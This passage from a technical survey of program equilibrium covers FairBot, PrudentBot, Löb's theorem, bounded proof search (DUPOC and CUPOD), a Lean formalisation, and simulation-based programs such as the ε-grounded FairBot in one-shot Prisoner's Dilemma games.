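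The working paper of the same title, Peters and Szentes (2009), explains why such contracts can't simply refer to the other players' actions. If two firms each promise to charge a high price provided the other does, the promises fit two outcomes, one with both prices high and one with both low. If each firm promises to charge strictly less than the other, no outcome fits. To avoid this, Peters and Szentes make contracts depend on the other contracts' texts, which are fixed before anyone acts. They give every text in a formal language its own number, called its Gödel code. A contract is a function that takes the codes of the other contracts and returns the actions its player may choose.

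Self-reference works much as it does in a quine. The construction starts with a template that has a gap marked x: "Cooperate if the other contract's code equals the code of the text made by writing x into the gap of the text with code x. Otherwise defect." If the template's code is g, writing g into the gap produces a contract that cooperates if the other contract's code equals the code of the template with g written into its gap. That text is the contract itself, so the contract cooperates only with its copy.

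With more players, each template has a gap for every player, and the codes of all the templates go into the gaps. Contracts with different texts can then refer to one another without containing one another. Each player takes the agreed action unless exactly one contract differs from the expected one, in which case the other players punish its author. If two or more contracts differ, the remaining players still take their agreed actions, whereas Tennenholtz's program would punish one of the deviators.

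Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem for these contracts when everyone knows the payoffs. Players can reach a combination of pure actions in equilibrium exactly when it gives each player at least their pure-strategy minimax payoff. Nobody has to accept less, because a player can submit a contract that permits every action and then choose the best one after seeing what the other contracts require. When players have private information, contracts can achieve less than a central planner who sets the rules for everyone. One difficulty is that a player's choice of contract may reveal what that player knows.

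They also object that Tennenholtz's proof doesn't rule out equilibria in which a player gets less than the minimax payoff. This worry is reasonable for rich programming languages, in which the other programs could tailor the punishment to a deviator's text, but Tennenholtz's language is too limited for that. A program in his language can only check whether another text equals one of the submitted texts, so the other programs respond the same way to every text that matches none of them. A player can work out that response, submit a new text that plays the best reply to it, and so get at least the minimax payoff.

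### What the contracts may test

A contract must be *definable*, meaning that some formula of the language specifies exactly which actions it permits for each combination of codes. A computer can't carry out every definable contract. A formula can express that a program never halts, although no algorithm can check this for every program. But the contracts in the folk theorem only compare codes, and Peters and Szentes note that Turing machines could do the same.

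Peters and Szentes nevertheless prefer definable contracts to Turing machines for two reasons. A definable contract always specifies an outcome, so they don't have to decide what happens when a machine runs forever. They also claim that a contract can test what another contract does, whatever its wording. Their example is a contract that cooperates if the other contract describes the same function as some fixed contract c*. They point out that a Turing machine can't do this, because it can respond only to the other machine's description.

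This claim is correct if the other contracts are computer programs, since "these two programs give the same output on every input" is a statement of arithmetic. It fails if the other contract can be any definable function. For any sentence S in the language, someone could write a contract that acts like c* if S is true and differently if S is false. A definable test for equivalence to c* would then define which sentences of the language are true, and Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula of such a language can do that.

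Even where the test is definable, there may be no way to find out its result. Peters and Szentes want players to be able to deduce from the contracts what they have to do. A contract that tests for equivalence could require cooperation even though neither the players nor a court would have a general method for determining that it does. Their approach defines the outcome in such cases, but Rice's theorem still limits what anyone can compute.

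### Keyword checks in two tournaments

Entrants in open tournaments can't count on strangers to submit identical texts, so some have written programs that search an opponent's source for telltale words. Oesterheld told Filan that many programs did this in an early tournament on LessWrong, which he placed in about 2014. He thought the winning program contained the expected words but defected anyway.

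Alex Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports a tournament among 21 functions written in the programming language Scheme. Each received its opponent's text and played every other entry once. Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. All three ignored their opponents' texts and acted randomly, and the winner defected more often than it cooperated. Luck affected the ranking a good deal, since when a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, Sy's program came third on average, behind one that cooperated with unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else.

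SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which came last with 20 points, cooperated with an entry by selbram because that program's text contained the word "quine", according to a commenter who read the code. Selbram's program defected in every match and tied for fourth place. Selbram had meant it to mimic its opponents rather than trick them, after checking that they could reproduce their own text properly, and had expected much more mutual cooperation. The last-placed program would also have cooperated with a simple program that always defects, because it cooperated with any program whose text contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread".

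The later tournament, Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, used short JavaScript programs. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, and each program had access to both texts, both programs' entry numbers and the history of the match. Mutual cooperation earned each program 2 points per game and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player 0. Of 62 submissions, 42 passed the checks for errors and rule-breaking.

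In this tournament, a program set r to 1 to cooperate and to 0 to defect. One entry, a keyword checker, cooperated if its opponent's text contained "r = 1" and otherwise defected. Another entry began with those characters, but its next instruction changed the value. It cooperated with entry number 2, defected against all other entries numbered below 14, and cooperated with later entries until they defected. If Manifold listed the public entries in order of submission, which seems likely from the scores, the checker was number 9. The checker would then have cooperated in every game against the other program and scored 0 each time, while the other program defected and scored 3. Overall, the checker scored about 55 points, below the average of 59.5, and the other program scored about 75.

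A third entry combined CliqueBot's comparison with a keyword check. It cooperated if the opponent's text equalled its own or didn't contain "Math", which JavaScript programs use to generate random numbers. The check may have kept it from cooperating with random players, but it would still cooperate with the program "r = 0;", which always defects. The entry scored about 48.

Anyone can add a word to a program without changing what the program does. CliqueBot's full comparison is safe because it allows no extra instructions, but for the same reason it would have recognised almost none of these entries. Filan, who also entered the Manifold tournament, still thought simple text checks were better than nothing for authors who couldn't fit a cleverer analysis into 240 characters. The winner managed to fit one in by running its opponents' programs to see how they would respond to defection. It scored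 85 points, one more than each program would have received if all 42 had always cooperated.

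## Searching for a proof about the other program

### FairBot

A player can avoid the weaknesses of both full text comparisons and keyword checks by requiring a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. Programs with very different texts can all be proved to cooperate, and adding words to a program that defects doesn't make it possible to prove that it cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it:

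```
1  search for a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with this program
2  if there is one, output Cooperate
3  otherwise, output Defect
```

PA stands for Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can code programs and their runs as numbers, so a claim about what a program outputs can be written as a statement of arithmetic. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line.

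A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true, and almost all mathematicians believe PA is sound. FairBot cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so if PA is sound, the opponent does cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

A proof search can therefore confirm that the opponent cooperates, but failing to find a proof doesn't show that it defects. The opponent may cooperate even though no proof of this exists, or the search may not have reached the proof yet. Whether a proof exists is semi-decidable, so line 1 as written may run forever. LaVictoire and colleagues first avoid this problem by letting their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately reports whether PA proves a given statement. A real program has to limit its search,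 which complicates the results, so it is easier to start with the oracle.

### True statements without a proof

Some halting programs cooperate with everyone even though PA cannot prove that they do. If PA could prove it for every such program, listing all of PA's proofs would eventually confirm each one, which no general method can do. The same argument applies to any sound system whose proofs a computer can check.

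The earlier examples used a program M that might never halt. If M searches for a contradiction in PA, we get a specific program with an unprovable property:

```
1  let n be the opponent's number in the list
2  check whether any of the first n texts is a proof in PA that 0 = 1
3  if so, output Defect
4  otherwise, output Cooperate
```

This program always halts, and it cooperates with everyone because PA is consistent. But a proof in PA that it cooperates with everyone would also show that no text is a proof of 0 = 1, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 rules out. A stronger system, PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove that the program cooperates with everyone. But if we replace PA with PA+1 in line 2, PA+1 can't prove that the new program cooperates with everyone.

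These gaps affect FairBot less than they affect a player who has to prove how a program acts against all opponents, such as one who wants to defect only against unconditional cooperators. FairBot only has to prove what its opponent does in one match. If a program halts and cooperates with FairBot, a step-by-step record of the run proves that it does, so FairBot cooperates with the program above.

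They also matter when the opponent's action depends on a search that may never end. Barasz and colleagues note that one can easily define pairs of programs whose outcome can't be settled in PA, in PA+1, or in any system obtained by repeating the step from PA to PA+1. FairBot's action depends on an unlimited search, so it isn't obvious that PA can settle what happens when two FairBots meet.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

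Each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other one does. A record of the run can't serve as the proof, because producing it leads to the same infinite regress as two programs that run each other. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that the two programs cooperate, even though mutual defection seems to fit the rules equally well.

His proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □φ stands for the statement "PA proves φ", which is itself a statement of arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA proves φ.

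By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ, even though PA is sound and every such implication is therefore true. When φ is "0 = 1", the implication is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA proved that claim, it would also prove 0 = 1, so Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the kind of self-reference that a quine uses. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and let Ψ be a sentence that is equivalent, provably in PA, to "if Ψ is provable, then φ". PA can then reason as follows:

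1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Checking its proof gives a proof of □Ψ as well, and Ψ and □Ψ together yield φ. So if Ψ is provable, φ is provable.
2. If φ is provable, then φ is true, by assumption. So if Ψ is provable, φ is true.
3. That conclusion is what Ψ states, so we have now proved Ψ.
4. Since we have a proof of Ψ, we know that Ψ is provable, and step 2 gives φ.

Now let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁", where the two versions may have different texts. PA proves each of these lines:

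```
1  □B → A                       FairBot₁'s rule
2  □A → B                       FairBot₂'s rule
3  (□A and □B) → (A and B)      from lines 1 and 2
4  □(A and B) → (□A and □B)     a proof of both gives a proof of each
5  □(A and B) → (A and B)       from lines 3 and 4
6  A and B                      from line 5, by Löb's theorem
```

Line 6 shows that PA proves both A and B, so each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates. They cooperate rather than defect because they act on proofs of cooperation. If they instead defected on finding a proof of defection and cooperated otherwise, the same argument would show that they both defect.

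Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. A player who switched programs could earn more than 3 only by defecting while the other player's FairBot cooperates, which is impossible.

The argument uses only the rules that the programs follow, so the two versions can be in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues add that the versions can even use different formal systems, provided both systems prove everything that some suitable common system proves. A FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", although the two systems contradict each other. However, the second FairBot is not safe. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 always defects, but the system with the false axiom proves that it cooperates, so the second FairBot cooperates with it and gets 0.

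### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets 3 where it could have had 4. PrudentBot avoids this by also asking how its opponent treats DefectBot, the program that always defects:

```
1  if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with this program,
   and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot,
   output Cooperate
2  otherwise, output Defect
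```

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both conditions. The payoffs to the player whose program is on the left are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The second condition needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search fails. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it can prove that FairBot will find no proof of cooperation and will defect. PA can't prove this, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

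LaVictoire and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. Much of what we interact with could count as an unconditional cooperator, so always cooperating in return would leave us worse off.

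No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the program it faces. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if PA proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

### Computing the outcomes

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler modal agents. An algorithm can compute what any two modal agents do against each other, even though no algorithm can do this for all pairs of programs.

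The algorithm works out the actions at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, "PA proves φ" counts as true if φ is true at every lower level. Every such statement counts as true at level 0, because there are no lower levels. A modal agent's rule mentions its opponents' actions only inside statements about provability, so its action at any level depends only on lower levels, and we can fill in the levels in order. The actions stop changing after a number of levels that we can calculate from the two rules, and each program's final action is the one it takes in the game.

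| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

Each row shows the action of the program named first. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" automatically counts as true there. FairBot defects at level 1 because DefectBot defects at level 0.

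PrudentBot takes one level longer to defect against CooperateBot. Its second condition is equivalent to "PA proves that, if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot". PA counts as inconsistent at level 0, so the conditional holds there, and PrudentBot still cooperates at level 1. But the conditional fails at level 1, so PrudentBot defects from level 2 onwards.

LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes these outcomes. It doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem because its inputs are modal rules, not arbitrary program texts. A modal rule can't express "run M for n steps", which the undecidability proofs for halting programs rely on. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program acts like FairBot, since that is a semantic property.

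The restriction to modal rules also explains why PrudentBot checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, so the agent has the same information about FairBot as about CooperateBot and must cooperate with both. To tell them apart, it has to check how they act against a third program.

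Modal agents come close to being behaviourist. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that the opponents act alike against everyone. It may treat them differently if they act alike but PA can't prove it. An agent that cooperates if PA is consistent, for example, cooperates with everyone, as CooperateBot does. But PA can't prove this, so FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the other agent.

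Programs that are not modal agents can still exploit modal agents. JustBot, for example, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. It acts exactly as FairBot does against every opponent, so no modal agent can exploit it. But JustBot checks how its opponent plays against FairBot, not how it plays against JustBot. A program that compares texts can therefore exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot, which leaves JustBot with a payoff of 0.

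### Limiting the length of the search

Without an oracle, a program must stop searching at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that search only for proofs of at most k characters. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit:

```
1  search all texts of at most k characters for a proof that the
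   opponent cooperates with this program
2  if there is one, output Cooperate
3  otherwise, output Defect
```

CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof of at most k characters that the opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. Both programs always halt. The outcome can depend on k even against a very simple opponent. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

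Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate with each other if k is large enough, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length that Andrew Critch published in 2019. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and academics what the two programs would do, around 95 percent incorrectly guessed that the searches would end without finding a proof and both programs would defect.

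Let p[k] be the statement that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate, so p[k] is true. The formal system can prove this implication for all k. Critch's theorem then gives a threshold above which the system proves p[k] for every k.

This single proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing out the number k, which takes about log k characters. The length of the resulting proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

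The theorem requires a proof system that can describe any computable function, write the number k in about log k characters, and use abbreviations. The system must also be able to prove that any valid proof of n characters is valid, using at most a constant times n characters. Critch and colleagues regard these properties as typical of real proof systems. The theorem doesn't specify how large k must be, and they list calculating the necessary lengths as an open problem.

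By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD(k) both defect when k is large. Each copy gets 1, while each copy of DUPOC gets 3, even though CUPOD looks like the more generous program because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

The default action also determines whether a program benefits from being hard to analyse. The unconditional cooperator that hid from an analyser gained only because its opponent cooperated in doubtful cases. DUPOC defects in doubtful cases, which removes this gain. Critch and colleagues observe that DUPOC does not cooperate with an opponent made of "spaghetti code", however cooperative that opponent is. CUPOD has the opposite weakness. A program that defects, but only after a calculation too long for a k-character proof to cover, gets 4 against CUPOD, while CUPOD gets 0.

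Critch and colleagues also consider a version of DUPOC for programs that act randomly. This version searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When q is at least 1/2 and k is large, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81.

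The main practical obstacle is search time. Checking every text in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, far more than any computer could check. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so a program may try promising proofs first. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC using the search methods of existing proof software could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer, but they leave this as an open problem.

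### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that, for large k, DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they should take opposite actions. Because DUPOC is unexploitable, it can't be the one that cooperates. But this argument has a gap, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so the two searches might not correspond.

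Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by constructing a proof system with the required symmetry. It consists of Peano arithmetic plus two constants, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. If we exchange the two constants throughout a proof, every line remains valid and the number of symbols stays the same, so a statement has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the exchanged statement does. The statements also have to refer to programs by name, so Duclaux and colleagues constructed names that change in the right way under the exchange.

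Swapping cooperation and defection turns DUPOC(k) into CUPOD(k), and CUPOD(k) into DUPOC(k). By this symmetry, when the two programs play each other, they take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. With the usual payoffs, DUPOC's player gets 4 and CUPOD's player gets 0. Unlike the result for two copies of DUPOC, this holds for every k.

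In this match, DUPOC finds no proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD finds no proof that DUPOC defects, though both statements are true. Both can be proved, since both programs halt and a record of each complete search would serve as a proof. But those proofs are longer than k, however much we raise that limit for both programs.

The theorem covers only this proof system and others with the same symmetry. In a system that coded cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, exchanging the actions could change the length of a proof, and the argument would no longer apply.

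### What Lean checks

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their results in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and it uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Language models wrote most of it, but this doesn't affect its validity because the kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it.

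The kernel can't check whether the definitions express what they are meant to. A reader who wants to rely on the results has to examine ten definitions, including those of proof length and of a program taking an action, and trust an existing Lean library of mathematical logic.

Some 96,000 of the lines concern an assumption about the length of a system's verification of its own proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this length is at most proportional to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit for their system, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The result that two copies of DUPOC cooperate therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption about the proof system.

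They also found an error in the 2022 article's account of a program called DIMCID(k), which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The article lists mutual cooperation as the outcome against CooperateBot. But if there were a short proof that DIMCID defects, it could be extended to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because a conditional with a false first half is true. DIMCID would find the longer proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore does defect when k is large, whatever the opponent does.

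### When a search fails

DUPOC and CUPOD act on what they can prove, but what they do often depends on a search that finds nothing. Another program that wants to predict them must then prove that the search fails, which can take a longer proof than the search itself allows. Consider a program that plays against its own copy:

```
1  search for a proof of at most k symbols that this program defects
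   against its own copy
2  if there is one, output Cooperate
3  otherwise, output Defect
```

If the search found a proof, the program would cooperate and the proved statement would be false, which is impossible in a sound system. The search therefore fails and the program defects. Any proof of this must be longer than k symbols, because otherwise the search in line 1 would find it.

For any number n, a formal system can prove that none of its proofs of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest proof of this fact has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are always enough.

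Several matches depend on the answer. In one, DUPOC(k) plays a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This program cooperates with DUPOC because its search fails. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that failure within k symbols. If it can, the proof system can also prove, in about k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction of about that length. Showing that the two programs cooperate would therefore settle the open question. Duclaux and colleagues analyse twelve programs in full. Of the 78 possible pairs, counting each program against itself, 69 have a proven outcome and nine depend on questions of this kind.

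PrudentBot runs into the same difficulty. With an oracle, it can prove in PA+1 that a search in PA fails. Duclaux and colleagues define a limited version that searches for both of its proofs in one system, within k symbols. This version must prove that its opponent will fail to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and the opponent's search may be as long as its own. Two copies of it cooperate and get 3 each if that proof fits within k symbols. Otherwise, they get 1 each.

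This casts doubt on the claim in the original work, by LaVictoire and colleagues, that all their theorems hold for limited programs with the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were not sure that existing results in logic could establish this for every modal agent. The claim is now a theorem for DUPOC, but for PrudentBot it may require giving the two searches different limits, since a program that has already used its only formal system has no stronger one available.

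### Attaching the proof

A player can spare the opponent the search by supplying the proof. George Necula developed this idea for software in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running it. In a program game, each player could submit a program with a proof of some claim about it, and the other program would need only a proof checker.

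Checking a proof is decidable and fast. A checker reads the text once and confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and that the last line is the promised claim about the submitted program. Finding a proof is harder because, however long a search has run without success, a longer proof may still exist. Critch and colleagues similarly point out that two copies of DUPOC finish in a tiny fraction of a second if both begin their searches with the known proof that they cooperate.

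Rice's theorem still applies to the claims, and some true claims have no proof. But the player who writes the program can usually choose one whose behavior is provable. Someone who wants to promise cooperation with everyone can submit "output Cooperate", which has a very short proof that it cooperates, instead of the program that looks for contradictions in PA. The programmer also knows why the program works, while an opponent who sees only the text would have to work that out.

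A player will attach only proofs that help it. For example, a player whose program always cooperates would not attach a proof of this when facing a PrudentBot, which defects against unconditional cooperators. Attached proofs therefore work best for claims that the player gains from having believed, such as "this program halts against every opponent" or "this program cooperates with every opponent that provably cooperates with it". The opponent can treat a missing proof as a refusal to make the claim.

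In the basic program game, both players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can attach a proof about the other's particular program without guessing its text. They can instead prove general claims, or exchange programs first and add the proofs afterwards.

Critch and colleagues imagine a similar arrangement between two institutions. Each inspects the other's policies and staff, and both sign a statement that they will cooperate, with the inspection records attached. If each institution's policy is to cooperate once it knows the other will, signing the statement makes it true, even though it is not a contract and contains no penalties. The argument has the same circular form as the one for two FairBots, but Critch and colleagues leave open whether Löb's theorem has a proof as direct as this statement suggests.

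### Programs that are hard to prove anything about

The programs in these theorems are all a few lines long and designed for analysis. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between these programs and neural networks such as large language models. They hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, will identify features that other programs can reason about.

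For a neural network, the practical difficulty of finding a proof matters more than undecidability. A network that performs a fixed number of calculations always halts, and if its input has a maximum length, there are only finitely many inputs to check. But there are usually far too many to check one by one. A network's behaviour also comes from numerical weights set during training, not from rules that a programmer wrote with a reason in mind. There may be no proof about all its inputs that is much shorter than a list of every case. Having the developers attach a proof to the network doesn't help if they can't produce one.

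Critch and colleagues argue that their results may extend to agents that don't use formal logic, as long as these agents can represent computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about how much effort a derivation takes. If so, more kinds of agents could do what DUPOC does. Their opponents would be no easier to analyse, though, and DUPOC defects against an opponent it can't analyse.

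Proving what a network will do in one match is much easier than proving how it treats every possible opponent. For one match, a record of the calculation is enough proof, and the simplest way to get that record is to run the network.

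## Running the other program

### A program that copies its opponent

Cooper and colleagues recommend running the other program when it is hard to interpret, as a large neural network is. The simplest way to use the result is to copy it:

```
1  run the opponent's program with this program's text as its input
2  output whatever it outputs
```

This program works well for a player who has to commit first. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, a second player who has read the program does best by cooperating, because it copies whatever the second player's program does. But if both players submit this program, the first copy runs the second, which runs the first again, and no copy ever reaches line 2.

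A counter would stop the loop but let an opponent exploit the program. Suppose version 0 always cooperates, and each later version n runs the opponent against version n − 1 and copies its action. Every version halts against an opponent that halts. But an opponent that recognises version n by its text can cooperate with version n − 1 in the trial run and defect against version n in the real game. Version n copies the cooperation, so the opponent gets 4.

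### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used a random number instead of a counter. His program is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small positive probability:

```
1  with probability ε, output Cooperate and stop
2  run the opponent's program with this program's text as its input
3  output whatever it outputs
```

Despite its name, it doesn't search for proofs as FairBot does. When two of these programs play each other, each program in the chain of runs stops at line 1 with probability ε. The chain reaches k runs with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The expected number of runs is (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01.

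The last program in the chain outputs Cooperate, and every earlier program copies this action, back to the one that is playing the game. The other player's program has its own chain, usually of a different length, which also ends in Cooperate. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate if they halt. Their texts and values of ε can differ, and one of the values can be 0.

Halting with probability 1 doesn't guarantee an answer by any particular time. With ε at 0.01, a chain exceeds 1,000 runs about four times in 100,000. An organiser who sets a fixed time limit would have to decide what happens when a chain exceeds it.

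### When defection doesn't pay

Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε, so the defector averages 1 + 3ε. This is no more than the 3 it could get by cooperating, as long as ε is at most 2/3.

To rule out every other deviation, let c be the probability that the opponent cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. The trial run and the real game give the opponent the same input, with random numbers from the same distribution, so c is the same in both. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c. The opponent gets 3 whenever its opponent cooperates, plus 1 whenever it defects itself, so its average payoff is

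3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c.

If ε is below 2/3, this increases with c, and the opponent does best by always cooperating.

A smaller ε discourages defection more strongly but takes more runs:

| ε | Expected runs against another ε-grounded FairBot | Payoff to DefectBot | Payoff to the ε-grounded FairBot against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
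| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

The last column shows that the ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike FairBot. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Tit for tat also loses a little to a constant defector, because it cooperates in the first round. He converts other repeated-game strategies into programs for one-shot games in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how much an opponent can exploit them.

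The strategy may respond only to the opponent's last action. This excludes "win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. A program following that strategy would need a second run to find out its own last action.

Filan thought the long chains were wasteful, because two proof-searching programs can cooperate without needing more computation as some ε shrinks. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that gives the program in a few lines of Python, also lists long run times as a weakness. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work. If it recognised the opponent as another ε-grounded FairBot, it could infer that copying "Cooperate" any number of times still gives "Cooperate", and skip the runs. By Rice's theorem, no compiler can recognise every program that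 behaves like the ε-grounded FairBot, but a compiler could run any unrecognised program in the ordinary way.

### What a run shows

Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of the simulated program's behaviour. It proves only that the program takes this action on this input with these random numbers. If the opponent is deterministic, running it on the text of the player's own program shows what it will do in the game. If the opponent uses random numbers, it will draw new ones in the game and may act differently.

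More runs give a better estimate of how often a randomized program cooperates, but they can't establish that it always does. A program that defects 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of cooperating in 100 runs out of 100. A finite set of runs also can't show what a program does on all inputs, since it may act differently on an input that wasn't tested.

The ε-grounded FairBot avoids both problems because it only needs to run the opponent on one input, the FairBot's own text, and doesn't have to estimate a probability. If the opponent cooperates 70 percent of the time, copying the result of a single run makes the FairBot cooperate about 70 percent of the time too, or 73 percent when ε is 0.1.

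### Unconditional cooperators

One run can't distinguish an opponent that always cooperates from one that cooperates conditionally. The ε-grounded FairBot gets the same result from running CooperateBot as from running its own copy, so it cooperates with both, as FairBot does.

A player that wants to exploit CooperateBot, or to avoid cooperating with such programs, needs to determine whether the opponent's output depends on the player's program, which is undecidable. Oesterheld told Filan that, little tricks aside, it is "difficult to tell whether the opponent is a CooperateBot in the relevant sense". The player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected, but the player's program is already fixed, so the question is about a program that nobody submitted. Filan added that a program can easily run its opponent against another program that defects, but it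 is unclear what would count as a defecting version of itself.

In a repeated game, a player can test the opponent's strategy during play. Someone playing tit for tat could defect in round 20, as Oesterheld suggested, and see whether the opponent retaliates. A program game has only one round, so the player has to choose a substitute for this test.

### Probing with a program that always defects

PrudentBot instead defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, since such an opponent's choice probably doesn't depend on whom it is playing. Oesterheld described this test to Filan as "hacky". He sees it as a check for particular kinds of CooperateBot, which he thinks is quite different from checking whether one's own defection would make the opponent defect.

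A two-line program is enough to separate the two questions:

```
1  if the opponent's text equals the text of DefectBot, output Defect
2  otherwise, output Cooperate
```

This decoy passes the probe because it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot can also prove that the decoy cooperates with it, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. But PrudentBot's player could have got 4 by submitting DefectBot with one extra space. The decoy's player would have got 0 by submitting CooperateBot, so the decoy's one additional line gains that player 3.

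The decoy's output depends on its opponent, since it treats DefectBot differently from everything else. Knowing only that this dependence exists would therefore mislead a player, who needs to know whether the decoy responds to the particular change the player is considering.

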